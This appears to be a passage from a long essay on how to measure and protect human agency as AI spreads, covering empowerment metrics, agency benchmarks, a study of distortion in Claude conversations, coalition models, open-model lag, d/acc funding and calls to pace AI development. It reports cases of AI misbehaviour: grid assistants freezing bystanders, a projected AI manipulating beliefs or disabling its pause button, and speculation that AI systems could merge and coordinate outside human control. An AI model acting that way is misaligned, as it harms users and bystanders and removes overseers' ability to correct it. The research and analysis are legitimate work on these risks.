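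Contracts could protect the council's ability to leave by requiring the provider to hand over records and settings in a form that rivals can use, limit price rises, and help with the move. Personal assistants could similarly let users take their stored memory to another company. This portability would help people change provider, but it would not help them do the work themselves. A company that makes an AI tutor could be paid when students pass an exam without AI, instead of for each month they use it. There seem to be no trials that measure whether staged handover, portable memory or such fees keep people less dependent.

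### Why one firm may not be able to afford them

Suppose two accounting firms compete for the same clients, and AI triples what an accountant can do in a day. One firm has its staff work without AI for one half-day a week. Counting a half-day's work without AI as one unit, each of its accountants produces 28 units a week, compared with 30 at the other firm, or about 7 percent less. If the other firm's prices give it a 5 percent profit, the first firm can't match them without losing money.

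An accounting firm that trains its staff to work without AI would benefit if the AI failed or the provider doubled its price, but the firm might go out of business first. Clients can't easily see which accountants could work without AI, so they have little reason to pay extra. The firm's best-trained staff may also leave for a rival, which gets their skills without paying to train them. Similarly, a student who does all the homework without AI will get worse marks than classmates who use it, unless most of the grade comes from an exam where AI isn't allowed.

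A rule that binds everyone can remove this disadvantage. Professional bodies could make regular practice without AI a condition of a licence, and governments could require portable records in every contract for public services. Firms in countries without such rules would still be cheaper, so the rules are easiest to apply to services that buyers can't get from abroad or that foreign firms need a local licence to provide. Airline pilots, for example, must regularly show in a simulator that they can cope with failures, and an airline can afford the training because its competitors have to pay for it too.

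## How can we measure whether a tool expands or erodes human agency?

A pilot's simulator test shows whether the pilot can still cope when the automation fails. Most people who use AI never take such a test, and the figures companies publish mostly measure adoption, such as how many people use a product and how often. These figures don't show whether people have gained or lost agency. Two software firms might both report that AI writes 90 percent of their code, even if programmers at one spend the time they save on deciding what to build while programmers at the other approve changes they no longer understand.

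The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this criticism of many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment. It suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. Interviews would help, but people don't always notice a loss, as the participants with weaker agents in Project Deal showed. So researchers have also looked for measures that don't depend on people's impressions.

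### Counting what a person can bring about

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which captures how much an actor's choices can affect what happens later. It is the greatest possible mutual information between the actor's actions, A, and the later state of the world, S:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much you learn about the state from knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing among the available actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the actor can reach. A traveller at a station with buses to four towns has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If an app finds connections to four more towns, the traveller's empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

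Actions with uncertain results count for less. If the drivers picked their destinations at random, the traveller could still end up in any of the eight towns but would have 0 bits, because the traveller's choice of bus would not affect the destination. A two-position switch that works in reverse 10 percent of the time gives 0.53 bits instead of 1.

Researchers can calculate empowerment without knowing what people want, which is useful because people change their minds and a tool may infer their goals incorrectly. But a choice between eight brands of toothpaste can therefore count as much as a choice between eight careers.

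The measure also doesn't account for what people know. In the online post's example, an AI hands you a remote control to the universe without telling you what the buttons do. If it has eight buttons with different results, you have 3 bits of empowerment, but only a one in eight chance of getting the result you want.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. It considers every goal a person might have and asks how likely they would be to achieve it, given what they know and how often they make mistakes:

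power = log₂ (sum of V^ζ over all goals)

V is the chance of achieving a goal, and setting ζ above 1 gives more weight to reliable results. With ζ = 2, a remote control with eight labelled buttons gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Without the labels, the user has a one in eight chance of achieving each goal, so the power is log₂ (8 × 1/64) = −3 bits.

On this measure, extra options can reduce someone's power. Suppose a person picks the option they want 95 percent of the time when there are two. In Heitzig and Potham's model of human error, this person has 1.6 bits of power with four options, 2.4 bits with nineteen and 1.5 bits with a hundred. Their power peaks at nineteen options, but they would then get what they wanted only about half the time. That might be fine for choosing a film but not a medical treatment, where a larger ζ would make more sense because it favours shorter menus. Someone therefore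 has to decide how much reliability matters before using the formula to judge whether a tool helps.

### When helping one person costs another

A tool can expand its user's agency by reducing someone else's. For example, a manager's AI assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in a simple computer game. A user, a bystander and an AI assistant share a five-by-five grid, where walls and boxes block some paths. The assistant serves only the user. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever they succeed.

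Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. They trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal, and another to infer the goal and help the user reach it. They measured the bystander's empowerment by estimating how much its next move affected where it would be three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant acting at random.

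| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when the assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal, or narrowed a passage and stood in it. Those that could freeze the bystander for three steps often did so when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistants that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistants already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to stop it.

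The definition counts any drop in empowerment, so the percentages don't show how much bystanders lost. Rates near 50 percent are also hard to interpret, because an assistant with no real effect could do slightly worse than a random one in about half of the layouts by chance. In some layouts the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left it there, which counts as disempowerment only because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have freed it. The 96 percent rate is much harder to explain by chance or the choice of comparison, and it shows that an assistant's objective can matter more than its abilities.

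Yang and colleagues also prove when such side effects add up to a loss. Suppose an assistant makes ten more moves than the random one that help the user at the bystander's expense, and the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits each time. The bystander is then worse off unless it gains at least 2 bits in other ways. This is little more than arithmetic, but it shows why testers should record how often an assistant makes such moves and how much the bystander loses from each.

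To address this, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Somebody would also have to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment. With many bystanders, the assistant would have to know what each of them could do.

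### Adding up the power of many people

A simple sum can also favour people who already have a lot of power. Suppose two people have two options each, or 1 bit each. If one loses all choice and the other gains a million options, their total rises from 2 bits to about 20.

Heitzig and Potham designed their population-wide measure to prevent this. Leaving aside how the measure treats the future, their AI tries to minimise the sum of 1/X across people, where X is roughly the number of goals a person can reliably reach. With two options each, the two people start at 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them is left with a single option, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum is more than 1 however much the other gains, and the AI would refuse the trade.

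But this protects a person's last choice only against the gains of one other person, and the combined gains of a large group can outweigh it. Taking away someone's last choice raises the sum by 0.5, while each person who goes from ten options to eleven lowers it by about 0.009, so small gains for 56 people would outweigh the loss. A stronger aversion to inequality would raise that number. A country that wanted to guarantee everyone a minimum of choice would do better to make that a separate rule.

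Heitzig and Potham have tested their approach only in a small grid with one simulated human. In all five runs, the AI fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way without information about where the human wanted to go. They expect that an AI maximising this measure might manipulate what people believe about one another, or disable its pause button if it estimated that it was very useful. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which develops the same approach, still lists manipulation and resistance to being paused as possible effects. These are good reasons not to make such a measure an AI's goal, but researchers could still use it to compare tools.

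The main problem with applying the measure to collective influence is that it scores each person by what they can achieve given how others are likely to behave. One citizen acting alone has almost no chance of stopping a government policy, whether or not the government has automated its offices. So if automation takes away the public's ability to stop the policy together, each person's score hardly changes. A good personal assistant could even raise everyone's score while the public loses that ability.

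### How assistants behave

Real assistants are too complicated for anyone to list every state their users could reach, so applied researchers look for signs that an assistant supports or undermines agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours, with 500 simulated messages for each behaviour. One AI model wrote the messages and checked their quality. Another graded the replies, starting from ten points and deducting points for each fault.

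| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for the most important missing fact | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value that the user holds | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
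| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

In one test, a student wanted help understanding a statistical result but did not want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, and got full marks. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and got zero.

Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation. The newest models tested asked clarifying questions far more often than most older ones, but Claude models' scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90 percent in the 3.5 generation to between 12 and 24 percent in the next. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants, but the drop suggests that developers can't assume a model's support for human agency will improve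 along with its other abilities.

To check the grading, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the AI grader's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The AI grader is fairly good at predicting what people think on average, but people disagree a lot about what supports agency. For example, an experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question, and some people want an AI companion.

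A harder problem is that nearly all the tests consist of a single message from a simulated user, so an assistant could get full marks and still leave real people unable to manage without it after a year of use. Sturgeon and colleagues call the benchmark a diagnostic tool, advise developers not to train for higher scores, and recommend randomised trials of how the tested behaviours affect people.

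A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), also found relatively low scores for supporting users' agency and thinking. No model passed its test of whether models intrude on users' planning, but the paper warns that the grading rules may be partly to blame.

### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examined real users instead of simulated ones. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest for three kinds of risk. Take someone who asks Claude about a plan to clear a local forest:

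- Reality distortion: they come to believe that the forest is only scrubland.
- Value judgement distortion: they adopt the view that jobs matter more than wildlife, although they don't really hold it.
- Action distortion: they submit a public comment that Claude wrote and that misstates their position.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion, and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

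These are signs of risk rather than harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. But in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about 1 in 5,600 they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret something may not go back and tell the chatbot.

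Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and rarely objected to the answer. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users generally preferred the potentially disempowering ones, but rated them below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or taken on judgements that were not their own. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, so satisfaction is a particularly bad measure of agency when the person has been misled.

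In the rated sample, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect changes in Claude, in its users or in which users give ratings, and the study can't separate these explanations. Its classifier was within one level of the human rating more than 95 percent of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

The study also defines empowerment narrowly. A prisoner counts as empowered if they have accurate beliefs and act on their own values, even though they have very few options and so very little empowerment in the formal sense. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless people need that skill to understand their situation or act on their values. A tool could therefore do well in such a study while making its users easier to replace.

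### Who can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, models groups instead of individual users. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome when they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

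In a committee of five people who decide by majority vote, any three can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal winning coalitions, all of them human. If AI systems take two seats, the human share of seats falls to 60 percent and only one of the ten coalitions is still entirely human, but AI can't decide anything alone. If AI takes a third seat, the human share falls only to 40 percent, but humans can no longer win without an AI vote, and the three AI systems can outvote them.

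AI can also gain power without a vote. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, describes agenda control as the most subtle way this can happen. If AI reduces a hundred applicants to a shortlist of three, a hiring committee of five people still casts every vote, but it can't choose any of the other 97. A count of coalitions would miss this unless it covered all the applicants.

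The model is most useful for studying leverage if it includes everyone whose cooperation a decision needs, not only those with a formal vote. In the benefits office that stopped payments to critics, for example, replacing the clerks with software could shrink the minimal coalition to the official who gave the order, even though AI has no say in the decision. Moon and Boudreaux define the end state of lost agency as a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit this definition, so the number of humans in a coalition is not enough to show whether the public has influence.

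It is hard to list everyone who could block a decision, because much influence is informal. Boudreaux also suggests watching simpler signs, such as how often people overrule AI, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system controls. None of these is conclusive alone. In June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits" that would use the model to assess new AI systems.

| Approach | Level | What it observes | What it misses |
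|---|---|---|---|
| Formal empowerment | Person | How many outcomes someone's actions can produce | Whether they know what their actions do, and whether the outcomes matter |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure | Person, added up over a group | How likely people are to achieve each possible goal | What people can achieve only together |
| Yang and colleagues' grid | Group | Whether helping one person reduces another's options | How real people would adapt |
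| Sturgeon and colleagues' benchmark | Person | Replies to single simulated messages | Effects on real users |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Person | Signs of distortion in real conversations | Lost skills, and what users would have done without AI |
| Moon and Boudreaux's coalitions | Society | Which groups can settle a decision | Informal influence that nobody has listed |

### A trial that could settle a claim

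A randomised trial could show whether a tool increases or reduces people's agency. Such trials are feasible. *Who's in Charge?* cites two from 2025 on the psychological effects of using AI over time, and neither found clear long-term benefits. But they measured well-being, and people can feel fine while losing influence.

Suppose a company claims that its AI delegate gives tenants more agency in dealing with their landlords. Researchers could randomly assign blocks of flats to three groups, offering the delegate to no tenants in the first, half in the second and all in the third. They would compare everyone who was offered the delegate, including those who never used it, with everyone who wasn't, because enthusiastic users may differ from other tenants to begin with.

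The half-and-half blocks would show how delegates affect tenants who don't have one. Suppose 40 percent of tenants in blocks without delegates get a repair within a month. In the mixed blocks, 60 percent of tenants with a delegate do, but only 30 percent of those without one. Comparing only tenants within the mixed blocks would suggest a gain of 30 percentage points. Compared with blocks without delegates, however, users gained 20 points, the others lost 10, and the average rose by only 5. If 42 percent of tenants get a repair within a month in blocks where everyone has a delegate, most of the users' advantage came from getting ahead of their neighbours in the queue.

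Detecting a 5-point difference reliably would take about 150 blocks of 20 tenants in each group, or 9,000 tenants in all, if tenants in the same block have slightly similar results. All of a landlord's blocks should be in the same group, because the landlord might otherwise neglect one block to satisfy tenants in another. A trial of this size is expensive, but large AI companies could randomise access to a new feature among far more people.

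As in the experiments on lost skills, the researchers should also test how tenants manage without the delegate. After a year, they could give tenants from every group a practice dispute to handle on their own. If former users did worse than tenants who had never had a delegate, the tool would have made them more dependent, even if it had won them more repairs.

Researchers could test whether tenants can contest the delegate's actions by inserting a few bad proposals, such as a settlement that gives up the deposit for no reason. Tenants would agree to such tests beforehand, and nobody would carry out the proposals. The online post on measuring disempowerment recommends this kind of test, but a commenter points out that it mostly catches failures researchers expect and misses those caused by an institution's incentives. The trial should therefore also record what happens when tenants report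 a real mistake, including how long the provider takes to correct it.

Tenants also need to be able to leave a provider or stop using a delegate. Researchers could pay a random fifth of the users to do one or the other, and measure how many hours this took, how much money it cost and which records the users lost. They should follow all the groups for at least two years, since landlords may respond with AI of their own and the provider may raise its price. To measure leverage, researchers could count how often a landlord gave up something it wanted, such as a rent increase for the whole block.

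The researchers should decide in advance which results would support the company's claim, and avoid combining them into a single score. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work closely with people, argues for separate measures of whether people can understand, choose, refuse and correct what an agent does. Separate measures would show a mixed result for a delegate that wins more repairs but makes tenants unable to leave, which an average could hide.

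Influence over a government is harder to test, because researchers can't assign half of a country's citizens to a different state. But a government that plans to automate its local offices could do so in stages, choosing by lot which cities go first. Researchers could then compare cities with and without automation on how many people must cooperate to carry out an order, and how often local officials or residents manage to stop one. They would have to start before the last city automates, while there are still cities without automation to compare.

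## Can tools that strengthen agency keep ahead of displacement?

A tool that protects people's influence has to improve about as fast as the AI that displaces them. A tenant's delegate could do well in a two-year trial and still be out of date by the time the results appear, if landlords have bought better AI in the meantime. Such tools also have to reach the public while institutions still need the public.

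### Copying the winning strategy

The most hopeful argument that people can keep up comes from an idea in game theory called strategy-stealing. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. The second player therefore can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy as if they were second.

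In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applies the idea to people with loyal AI who compete against AI that nobody controls. He assumes that people with similar resources can copy any strategy the uncontrolled AI uses to gain influence over the future, and gain about as much. People who start with 99 percent of the world's resources should then end up with about 99 percent of the influence. Christiano offers this as a rough approximation and discusses many ways it could fail.

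Citizens could apply the same reasoning to companies and governments, but only if they have AI comparable to their rivals', starting resources, and values that are as easy to act on as a company's profit motive.

The condition about resources fails for anyone who owns little besides their labour. Suppose a worker has 10,000 dollars in savings and earns 40,000 dollars a year, while an investor has 1 million dollars and no wage. If investments return 10 percent a year, the wage is worth as much as 400,000 dollars of capital, so the worker has 29 percent of their combined resources. If AI then drives the wage to zero, the worker's share falls to 1 percent. It stays there even if the worker's delegate invests as well as the investor's, because both fortunes grow at the same rate. Strategy-stealing would have preserved the 29 percent share only if the worker had received 400,000 dollars of shares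 when the wage disappeared.

The worker can't keep even the 1 percent for long. Savings of 10,000 dollars return 1,000 dollars a year, which isn't enough to live on, so the worker has to spend the savings too. The investor can live on half of the returns and reinvest the rest, and a company that runs entirely on AI could reinvest everything. Christiano accepts that people who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it, but the worker may care a great deal and still lose influence because the savings have to cover living expenses.

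The strategy-stealing argument also compares groups with equal resources. A million people with $10,000 each own as much as a company worth $10 billion, but they can copy its strategy only if they act together. Even when bargaining is easy, they can still free-ride or misstate what a deal is worth to them.

### What a lag costs

Technology could help most with the remaining condition, comparable AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, found that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a delegate m months behind the leading model can complete tasks 2^(−m/3.6) times as long as those the leading model can complete.

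| Months behind | Share of the leader's task length | Task length if the leader manages 27 hours | Share if task length doubled every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 22 hours | 68% |
| 3 | 56% | 15 hours | 31% |
| 6 | 31% | 8.5 hours | 10% |
| 12 | 10% | 2.7 hours | 1% |

The percentages are more reliable than the task lengths in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, so a delegate three months behind would still manage tasks 53 to 59 percent as long as the leader's. But the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

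Real delegates may well lag by this much. People who want a delegate that no company can withdraw need an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the leading open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each one's score on an index of AI progress. The best, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. At METR's doubling time, they could handle tasks about 56 and 33 percent as long as the leader could. These percentages are rough, because the index doesn't measure task length and a model can catch up on one measure while trailing on the other.

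Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. No better open model appeared over the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. A lag measured on release day therefore understates how far behind open models usually are. If a new open model came out every four months and was two months behind at release, its users would be six months behind just before the next release.

Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on older METR data. It calculates that closed models could manage tasks 1.74 times as long, assuming that the length they can manage doubles every 5.5 months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3. A constant lag therefore puts open models at a greater disadvantage as progress speeds up, and METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has already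 roughly doubled in speed. If that happened across the industry, a delegate three months behind would be as badly off as one six months behind is now.

AI companies also have models they haven't released. If a company's private model is three months ahead of its public one, an open-weight delegate that trails the public model by three months is six months behind the private one. An insurer usually can't buy the private model either, so this extra gap separates nearly everyone from a few AI companies.

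A lag behind the best models does little harm when the task stays the same and nobody is working against the user. Mozilla estimates that both open and closed models can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. If legal and office work resembles METR's software tasks, that would include most benefit claims and letters about parking fines. By Mozilla's figures, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. People with very little money will soon be able to afford last year's ability, but it may not be enough in a lawsuit or a negotiation if the other side has a more capable AI.

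### Who pays for each kind of AI

An employer that replaces 100 clerks earning $50,000 a year each saves $5 million a year, so it would pay almost that much for software that does their work. The developer has to persuade only one customer, and that customer can measure the savings on its payroll.

Tools that protect the public rarely have such a customer. Auditing software that cost 5 million dollars a year to run and saved 10 million bank customers 2 dollars each would create 20 million dollars of benefit, but hardly anyone would bother to pay for a 2-dollar saving they would get anyway. The banks would lose the same 20 million, and each would have enough at stake to hire people to get around the software.

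Personal delegates are easier to fund, because users pay for a service that they alone receive. But sellers may pay the provider more than users do, which gives the provider a reason to be disloyal to users. Basic public agents and vouchers would help people who can't pay, but they wouldn't make the models behind the agents any newer.

Large organisations can also spread the cost of adopting AI over far more cases. A company that spends 1 million dollars connecting AI to its records pays 1 dollar per claim if it handles a million claims, whereas a customer may set up a delegate for a single dispute. Even professional developers find running open models hard. In a survey that Mozilla reports, they put open models into use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Among the problems they named were infrastructure costs (27 percent) and maintenance (24 percent), while only 17 percent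 named poor performance. Most tenants would therefore depend on a company to run an open model for them.

But individuals have been faster to adopt AI at first. Customers used chatbots to write complaints to American lenders, apparently before the lenders screened for AI-written complaints, because customers don't need a legal department's approval. Institutions probably catch up once they change their procedures, and then gain more from each improvement in the models than individuals do.

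### Speeding up protective technologies

If markets favour displacement, donors and governments could fund the technologies that markets neglect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, delaying dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development. It doesn't require anyone to stop a technology forever, only to have protections ready before the dangerous technology arrives.

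In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the idea into a programme called d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. A d/acc technology should be more useful for protecting people than for attacking them, and it shouldn't give more power to a central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a future epidemic in which cheap air testers detect a new virus and anyone with standard medical equipment can make the vaccine from public instructions. The epidemic dies out within two months because air filters already slow the virus, and enough people wear a mask when their tester detects it and stay at home if they test positive.

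Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, has published a map of existing projects that ranges from biosecurity to digital identity and civic technology. The start-up incubator Entrepreneur First has a programme called def/acc for founders who want to build defensive technology, according to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' interview with Buterin. In January 2026 Buterin set aside about 43 million dollars for secure, open software and hardware, according to ForkLog. But in the same month, Merge Labs raised almost six times as much for brain interfaces it hopes to sell. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, written for Gitcoin, Owocki (2026) says that d/acc "has a funding problem" and wants a system to identify which projects actually reduce harm and direct money to them.

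Buterin thinks the problem is partly inherent in d/acc, because a company usually makes money by controlling something that others need, and d/acc aims to minimise such control. He reports that the leading projects in most of d/acc's fields are proprietary. One remedy he has worked on is quadratic funding, in which a central fund tops up small donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give 1 dollar each, the project gets 100² = 10,000 dollars, of which 9,900 come from the fund. If one person gives 100 dollars, the fund adds nothing.

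This reduces free-riding, because one more donor with 1 dollar would bring the project another 201 dollars. In practice the fund is limited, so organisers scale the payments down. Somebody still has to supply the money, and one person who poses as 100 donors can drain the fund. Buterin adds that quadratic funding tends to become a popularity contest, in which money goes to the apps people see rather than the software those apps depend on.

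His newer design, deep funding, asks jurors easier questions. People are bad at judging what something is worth overall. In a well-known study, they offered about 80 dollars to save birds, whether 2,000 or 200,000 of them. Jurors in deep funding compare two projects at a time and decide which contributed more to a third. Competing AI models fill in the comparisons the jurors didn't make, and the models that agree best with the jurors determine how the money is divided. A few hundred careful answers could then guide payments to thousands of projects, though anyone who can influence the jurors gains a great deal.

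Parts of d/acc wouldn't address displacement even with better funding. Buterin proposes a defence against each of three ways AI could take over the world: hacking computers, making a plague, and convincing people to trust it or distrust each other. These defences don't apply when an employer replaces workers with cheaper software, because the employer isn't attacking anyone. The programme's social tools, such as Polis, are more relevant, but they don't change the employer's reasons for buying the software either.

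### Slowing the race

The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling was that there may be too little time to build everything on his list, because AI that matches people might be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, governments would also have to slow the dangerous technologies.

Buterin proposes two stopgaps. Legal liability for harm would give AI users and developers a reason to be careful. He would consider extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, so that they secure it in advance. If that isn't enough, he wants governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI computers would contain a chip that stops them unless three international bodies approve their operation every week. The same approval would cover every machine, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its army.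 Buterin expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today, so he sees both measures as ways to gain time for protective technology.

In 2026, people inside the AI industry called for slowing AI development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor, but he opposes a general pause.

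Even a short wait could help people's delegates. If a company that builds a new generation of models every six months had to wait two or three months after each one, the cycle would lengthen to eight or nine months. If each generation still brought the same improvement, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to between 4.8 and 5.4, and a delegate three months behind would manage 65 to 68 percent of the leader's task length instead of 56. Open-weight developers abroad might not have to wait at all, in which case the lag would shrink. That would help delegates, but it is also why the leading companies and governments would be reluctant to slow down alone.

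David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford assessments that would bankrupt a small rival. But the letter's signatories work for the companies that would have to slow down, and a wait that applies only to much stronger models would mostly constrain the leading companies.

The case for pacing is strongest if AI is about to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's study of Anthropic as evidence that it is. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI with little human help, less than a year away. METR's estimate ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate of progress. Without a slowdown, public funding and new laws would almost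 certainly arrive too late if the true figure is near 3, but they might have several years if it is near 1.3.

### What the disagreement turns on

People who disagree about pacing often disagree about how fast AI will change organisations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also argued for agent advocates, expect this to take decades. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain staff. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption will also be limited by how fast people can change the way they work, and will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Institutions would then have time to adapt, and many people would have jobs directing and checking AI.

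Some recent evidence supports them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with records of real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts. If ability in real work doubled every 7.2 months, a delegate three months behind could handle tasks 75 percent as long as the leader's.

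Payroll data also fit a slow start, since they show fewer openings for young people in jobs exposed to AI but no widespread losses. However, new companies don't have to reorganise, so a firm that starts with AI and five employees can take customers from a 500-person firm that is still redesigning its procedures. Slow adoption also doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment. The extra time helps only if institutions use it to protect people's influence, and an organisation that gradually needs fewer people may use it to reduce its workforce.

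Séb Krier also disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether institutions will go on honouring bargains, votes and court rulings when they no longer need people's work. Krier expects decentralised agents to do much of the work of settling conflicts and checking those in power, as long as courts enforce the bargains. Kulveit and colleagues agree that such tools help, but think institutions will still have less and less reason to serve people.

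Norway is the best evidence for optimism. It had strong courts and elections before it discovered oil, and it has put much of the revenue into a fund for the whole country. Formal control can therefore survive a source of income that needs few workers. But like other oil states, Norway still needs its people as soldiers and officials.

People can support pacing without settling either question if they think that the danger is serious and that a slowdown would work. Its success depends on whether rival companies and countries can verify that the others have slowed down. Verification is partly a technical problem, which is why the employees ask for tools in their letter.

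### When AI systems cooperate with each other

Even if each person's delegate is as good as a company's AI, people could still lose, because AI systems may find it easier to work together than people do. Wei Dai, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), suggests that they might do this by merging. Two AI systems that each have a utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is, could build a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their scores. They would then not need a contract or a court, because neither could cheat the other. By contrast, when human companies merge, the employees keep their own aims and still hide things from one another.

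A delegate under human control couldn't easily join such a merger. Dai points out that an AI system its owner can shut down or alter is a poor partner for one that nobody can. The owner would have to give up that control or persuade the other side to accept it. If merging turns out to be a large advantage, people may have to choose between a delegate they control and one that can keep up with merged systems.

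Merging is speculative, and critics have good reasons to doubt it. Current language models don't contain an explicit formula for their goals, so there is nothing obvious to combine. Reading another system's code might reveal as little about its intentions as a brain scan reveals about a person's. The agents also failed to barter without an exchange, which suggests that intelligent systems don't automatically cooperate.

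Organisations have a simpler advantage that requires no merger. A company can run 10,000 copies of one model with the same instructions, and all of them work for the same principal. The delegates of 10,000 tenants may also be copies of one model, but they serve 10,000 people who want different things. The delegates can't agree on more than their principals would accept, however well they communicate.

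### The delegate that no longer needs its principal

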